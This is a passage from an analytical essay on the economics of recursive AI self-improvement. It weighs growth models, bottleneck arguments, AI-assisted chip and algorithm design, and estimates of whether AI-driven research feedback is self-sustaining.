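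*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own models, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they train on much less data than a young child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. The text used to train a large language model in early 2024 was about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much. He concludes that most of what people know about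 the world comes from seeing and acting in it, and that a system trained on text will lack that knowledge. He has also argued that a model that writes one token after another must eventually go wrong, because its errors compound.

The data argument is weaker than it looks, since children born blind get almost none of those 10¹⁵ bytes and still learn to talk and reason. The argument from compounding errors depends on models being unable to notice and correct their mistakes, and the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' tests completed far longer tasks than that argument would predict. LeCun could still be right that language models will never plan a route through a cluttered kitchen or learn a new trade in a few weeks. That would leave a large class of tasks to people, but it wouldn't undo the change since 2003, because computers can already do at least part of the work of diagnosis and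 legal writing.

### Labour that grows like capital

Economists usually treat labour as the input that society can't build more of. The number of workers depends on births and migration, and each worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Machines are capital, which grows as fast as people are willing to invest. If a trained model does a researcher's work, research labour becomes a form of capital.

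Growth theory suggests why this could matter so much. In a standard model, new ideas appear at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *A* is the stock of ideas and *R* the research effort. A *λ* below one means that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A *φ* below one means that discoveries don't come fast enough, as *A* grows, to keep its percentage growth steady on a fixed amount of effort. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set *λ* to 1 and *φ* to −2. With those values, keeping ideas growing by 1% a year takes research effort that grows by 3% a year.

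*R* can't grow much faster than the population for long while people do the research, but if machines do it, *R* grows with the stock of machines. More ideas raise output, some of the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that growth can then accelerate without limit, provided machines entirely take over producing both goods and ideas.

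MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running models grows 2.5× a year, and that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. The number of AI researchers of a fixed quality that developers could run would therefore grow 25× a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year, so MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of a 2,400% annual increase to a 4% one. The gap in doubling times is smaller but still very large, at about 11 weeks for AI and 18 years for people.

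The 25× is probably too high because it counts better chips twice. They are part of the 2.5×, and they also account for part of the fall in token prices, which is the main source of the tenfold figure. Removing the 49% annual improvement in AI chip performance per dollar leaves about 17×. If token prices fall by only a factor of five a year, the lowest estimate, the same correction leaves about 8×.

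This hardly affects the conclusion, though, because the argument requires much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what it would take to get a century of technological progress in ten years. In the growth model with *λ* = 1, a given set of discoveries takes the same total effort whether people make them quickly or slowly. A century of research at 4% growth adds up to about 1,260 years of work at today's level. To fit that into a decade, research effort must grow roughly 850-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own calculation gives 600-fold, and they allow another factor of ten or more for experiments and equipment.

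In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows 5× a year. Over ten years, it grows by a factor of about ten million, enough for more than 300 years of progress. Even if researchers get in each other's way so badly that doubling their number raises the rate of progress by only 40%, the scenario gives about 220 years of progress.

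So the calculation is fairly robust, but its starting point is a weakness. MacAskill and Moorhouse start it when AI systems can together do almost all the cognitive work of research, which they think is likely within two decades. Until then, a 25-fold increase in machine effort mostly means much more of the work that machines can already do.

The best-known description of this idea is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagined a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he wrote that such systems might arrive within one to two years, according to Fortune (2026).

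The number of copies is the least controversial part of this, since estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run already reach the tens of millions. But a million copies of one model are less varied than a million people. They tend to make the same mistakes, so one copy is a poor check on another, and a new idea that doesn't occur to the first copy may not occur to the rest.

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when something else may be the limit, and he doesn't claim that so many geniuses would transform everything at once. Other limits include the speed at which cells grow, the shortage of data for choosing between theories in particle physics, and the laws that clinical trials have to follow. He still thinks that talent is often the limit in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress,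 and that having more talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries tenfold. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

That example supports him, but he chose it after the fact. Nobody can count the discoveries that even a brilliant biologist would have missed without a better microscope.

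### The slowest tasks

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, disputes the claim about growth. He accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly but argues that output depends on the tasks that improve slowest.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years spent on thinking and analysis and seven on laboratory work and trials. An AI that did all the thinking and analysis instantly would cut the total to seven years, so a company could develop 1.43 times as many drugs in the same time. Making the AI faster still would not shorten the remaining seven years.

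Jones and Tonetti generalise this. If tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At *σ* = 0.5 the formula reduces to 1 / (1 − *s*), and setting *s* = 0.3 gives the drug example. The next table gives the formula's results for three cases.

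| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work that needs only a computer (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | 3.4× |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for *σ* and report 18% for the middle case. The answer depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody can measure for an economy in which a third of the work is free.

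History partly supports the objection that this is not a new kind of step. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), citing Jones's work, reports that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. Electric light, engines and antibiotics didn't change that rate either. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) remarks that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

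Those who argue for a new step can reply that machines are now taking over tasks such as deciding which matrix to invert. That would matter because, in Jones and Tonetti's own accounting, most productivity growth comes from moving more tasks to machines rather than from using faster machines on the same tasks. They estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used for tasks already automated.

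Jones and Tonetti then simulate future automation of both goods and ideas. If automation continues as it has in private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives their fast case as 13% growth by 2040 and predicts at least 30%, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

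These simulations depend on a shaky measurement, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in each period. In their main estimate, the productivity of machines in private business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

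MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the objection about slow tasks differently. They argue that technological progress is an average over fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if drug trials remain slow. Jones could agree, because he is talking about output, which depends on food, buildings and care as well as theorems. Some fields could quite possibly produce a century's worth of new ideas in a decade while GDP rises only modestly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks.

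### Normal technology, and how to tell

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By normal they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects, but over decades. They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the slow spread of those products through hospitals, courts and factories. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much future work to consist of controlling AI systems.

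The argument is strongest for work inside existing institutions, such as hospitals and courts. It is weaker for work that doesn't depend on them, such as programming, where a model's output can be in use within hours. It also has little bearing on whether machines can do a new class of tasks, because an economy can take forty years to absorb something new, as it did with electricity.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, reasoned that if information technology were about to drive runaway growth, economic statistics should show signs of it. Growth in productivity and wages should accelerate. Capital should earn a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach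 the levels his model associates with runaway growth.

His data end before ChatGPT, but more recent evidence points the same way so far. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Economists' forecasts differ, but most are for small gains. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7.

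There is no sign yet of faster growth in the economy as a whole, but tests like Nordhaus's could well miss a change that had already begun. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation has three possible futures: growth eventually explodes, keeps rising slowly, or drops back to about 0.5% a year because people keep doing 3% of the tasks forever. The three are practically indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so today's GDP figures can't be used to tell which of them, if any, is right.

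### AI that helps to build AI

A self-reinforcing process needs AI to improve either chips or models. The best-known attempt to improve chips is AlphaChip. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could place the large blocks of memory on a chip. It places the blocks one at a time and gets a score for wire length and crowding at the end. They said its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers and took under six hours instead of months. Google has used it on several generations of TPU.

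Other researchers dispute the result. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that it generally did worse than commercial design software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the pre-training on earlier layouts, used much less computing power and stopped training too soon. Google doesn't publish its TPU layouts, so outsiders can't settle the dispute by checking them. Even if Google is right, placing blocks is only one step in designing a chip, which takes years.

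AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a broader reach. A Gemini language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. Google reported these gains:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.
- A faster multiplication routine cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%.
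- A simpler arithmetic circuit was due to go into a future TPU.

Gemini made Gemini cheaper to train, so this is a real feedback loop, but a weak one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training methods improve 2.1-fold a year, at which rate a 1% saving equals about five days of ordinary progress. Such gains are also limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a routine already running at 50% of a chip's peak can at most double in speed.

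The speed of a feedback loop matters as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes AI self-improvement with three quantities: how much a more capable AI adds to research productivity, how long an improvement takes to benefit research, and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. A new training routine can benefit research within weeks, while a better circuit has to wait years for the next chip.

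### What the laboratories measure

The use of AI inside the laboratories has grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff pasting short snippets of code from chatbots in 2023 and having agents write entire files from 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

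These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and more code isn't necessarily more progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is little reason to think that people have become better at judging their effect.

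METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution in dollars, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33×. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, but called the figure very uncertain. It then let six AI models start from an advanced version and spend up to $10,000 each on computing and operation. The models have made only small contributions so far.

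### Is the feedback strong enough?

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to better AI, others for feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others for AI that improves itself with no people involved. AlphaEvolve already meets the loosest of these definitions. The paper they wrote with seven other economists uses a stricter criterion, self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

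Their answer depends on a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to research is how much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is taken to be 1. Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' benchmark results on one scale. A 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, so the last quantity is 6.5 (0.065/0.01). The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research more than about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

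The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, when the benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have added 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

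At 9%, the product is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms then leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. This feedback would more than double the effect of each human discovery and then die away. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback even weaker.

However, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration very loose and say the result is not very secure. The figure of 3× a year for algorithms covers only pre-training. With Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year for all of training, and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the estimate of 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, and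 counting that would raise the threshold again.

The 9% is also an average over the period since early 2025. A point gained by a model that can already run experiments is probably worth more than a point gained by a chatbot, so the economists expect the figure to be rising. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is the most reasonable reading of the data, but a somewhat different answer would fit almost as well.

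Amodei's company stands to gain the most from such a loop, but in a footnote to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would probably help build more powerful AI with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the essay gives no reason why progress would stop near the level of the best humans.

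Feedback could also be strong only in a narrow area. Code optimisations and much of mathematics are easy to check automatically, unlike most paid work. AI might therefore get rapidly better at making AI more efficient without getting much better at other work. The process would then reinforce itself for a time with little effect on the economy.

### Compute or thought

Whether the feedback can grow much stronger depends on what limits AI research. Millions of AI systems working as researchers would speed it up enormously if the main shortage is of good ideas and people to carry them out, but would help much less if it is of chips, because they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

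Laboratories use a lot of chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%. Another estimate is that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose, then, that thinking accounts for a third of research spending and computing for two thirds, and that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by some factor while the number of chips stays the same.

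| How well thought replaces computing | 10× the thought | 1,000× the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | 1.4× the research | 1.5× |
| Moderately (*σ* = 1) | 2.2× | 10× |
| Well (*σ* = 2) | 3.0× | 126× |

The three cases differ by a factor of about two with ten times the thought, and by a factor of more than 80 with a thousand times. Today's laboratories are closer to ten times than to a thousand, so their experience is a poor guide to which case is correct.

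In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether thought can replace computing by comparing how leading laboratories split their spending between staff and computing as the prices of the two changed. In one version of their analysis, thought replaced computing easily. In another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, thought hardly replaced computing at all. The economists who later worked with them call the findings inconclusive and suggest a direct test in which a laboratory randomly varies how much staff and computing each team gets.

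MacAskill and Moorhouse think that abundant thought would make up for much of the shortage. If experiments were the limit, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most informative ones and analyse the results. That is plausible for experiments that people currently design in a hurry, but extra thought helps less if the only way to learn how a method behaves in a very large model is to train one.

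Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest improvements help mainly at large scale, which is a reason to worry about this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which a model's ability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. Better algorithms then help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, even a perfect automated researcher could add nothing without more chips.
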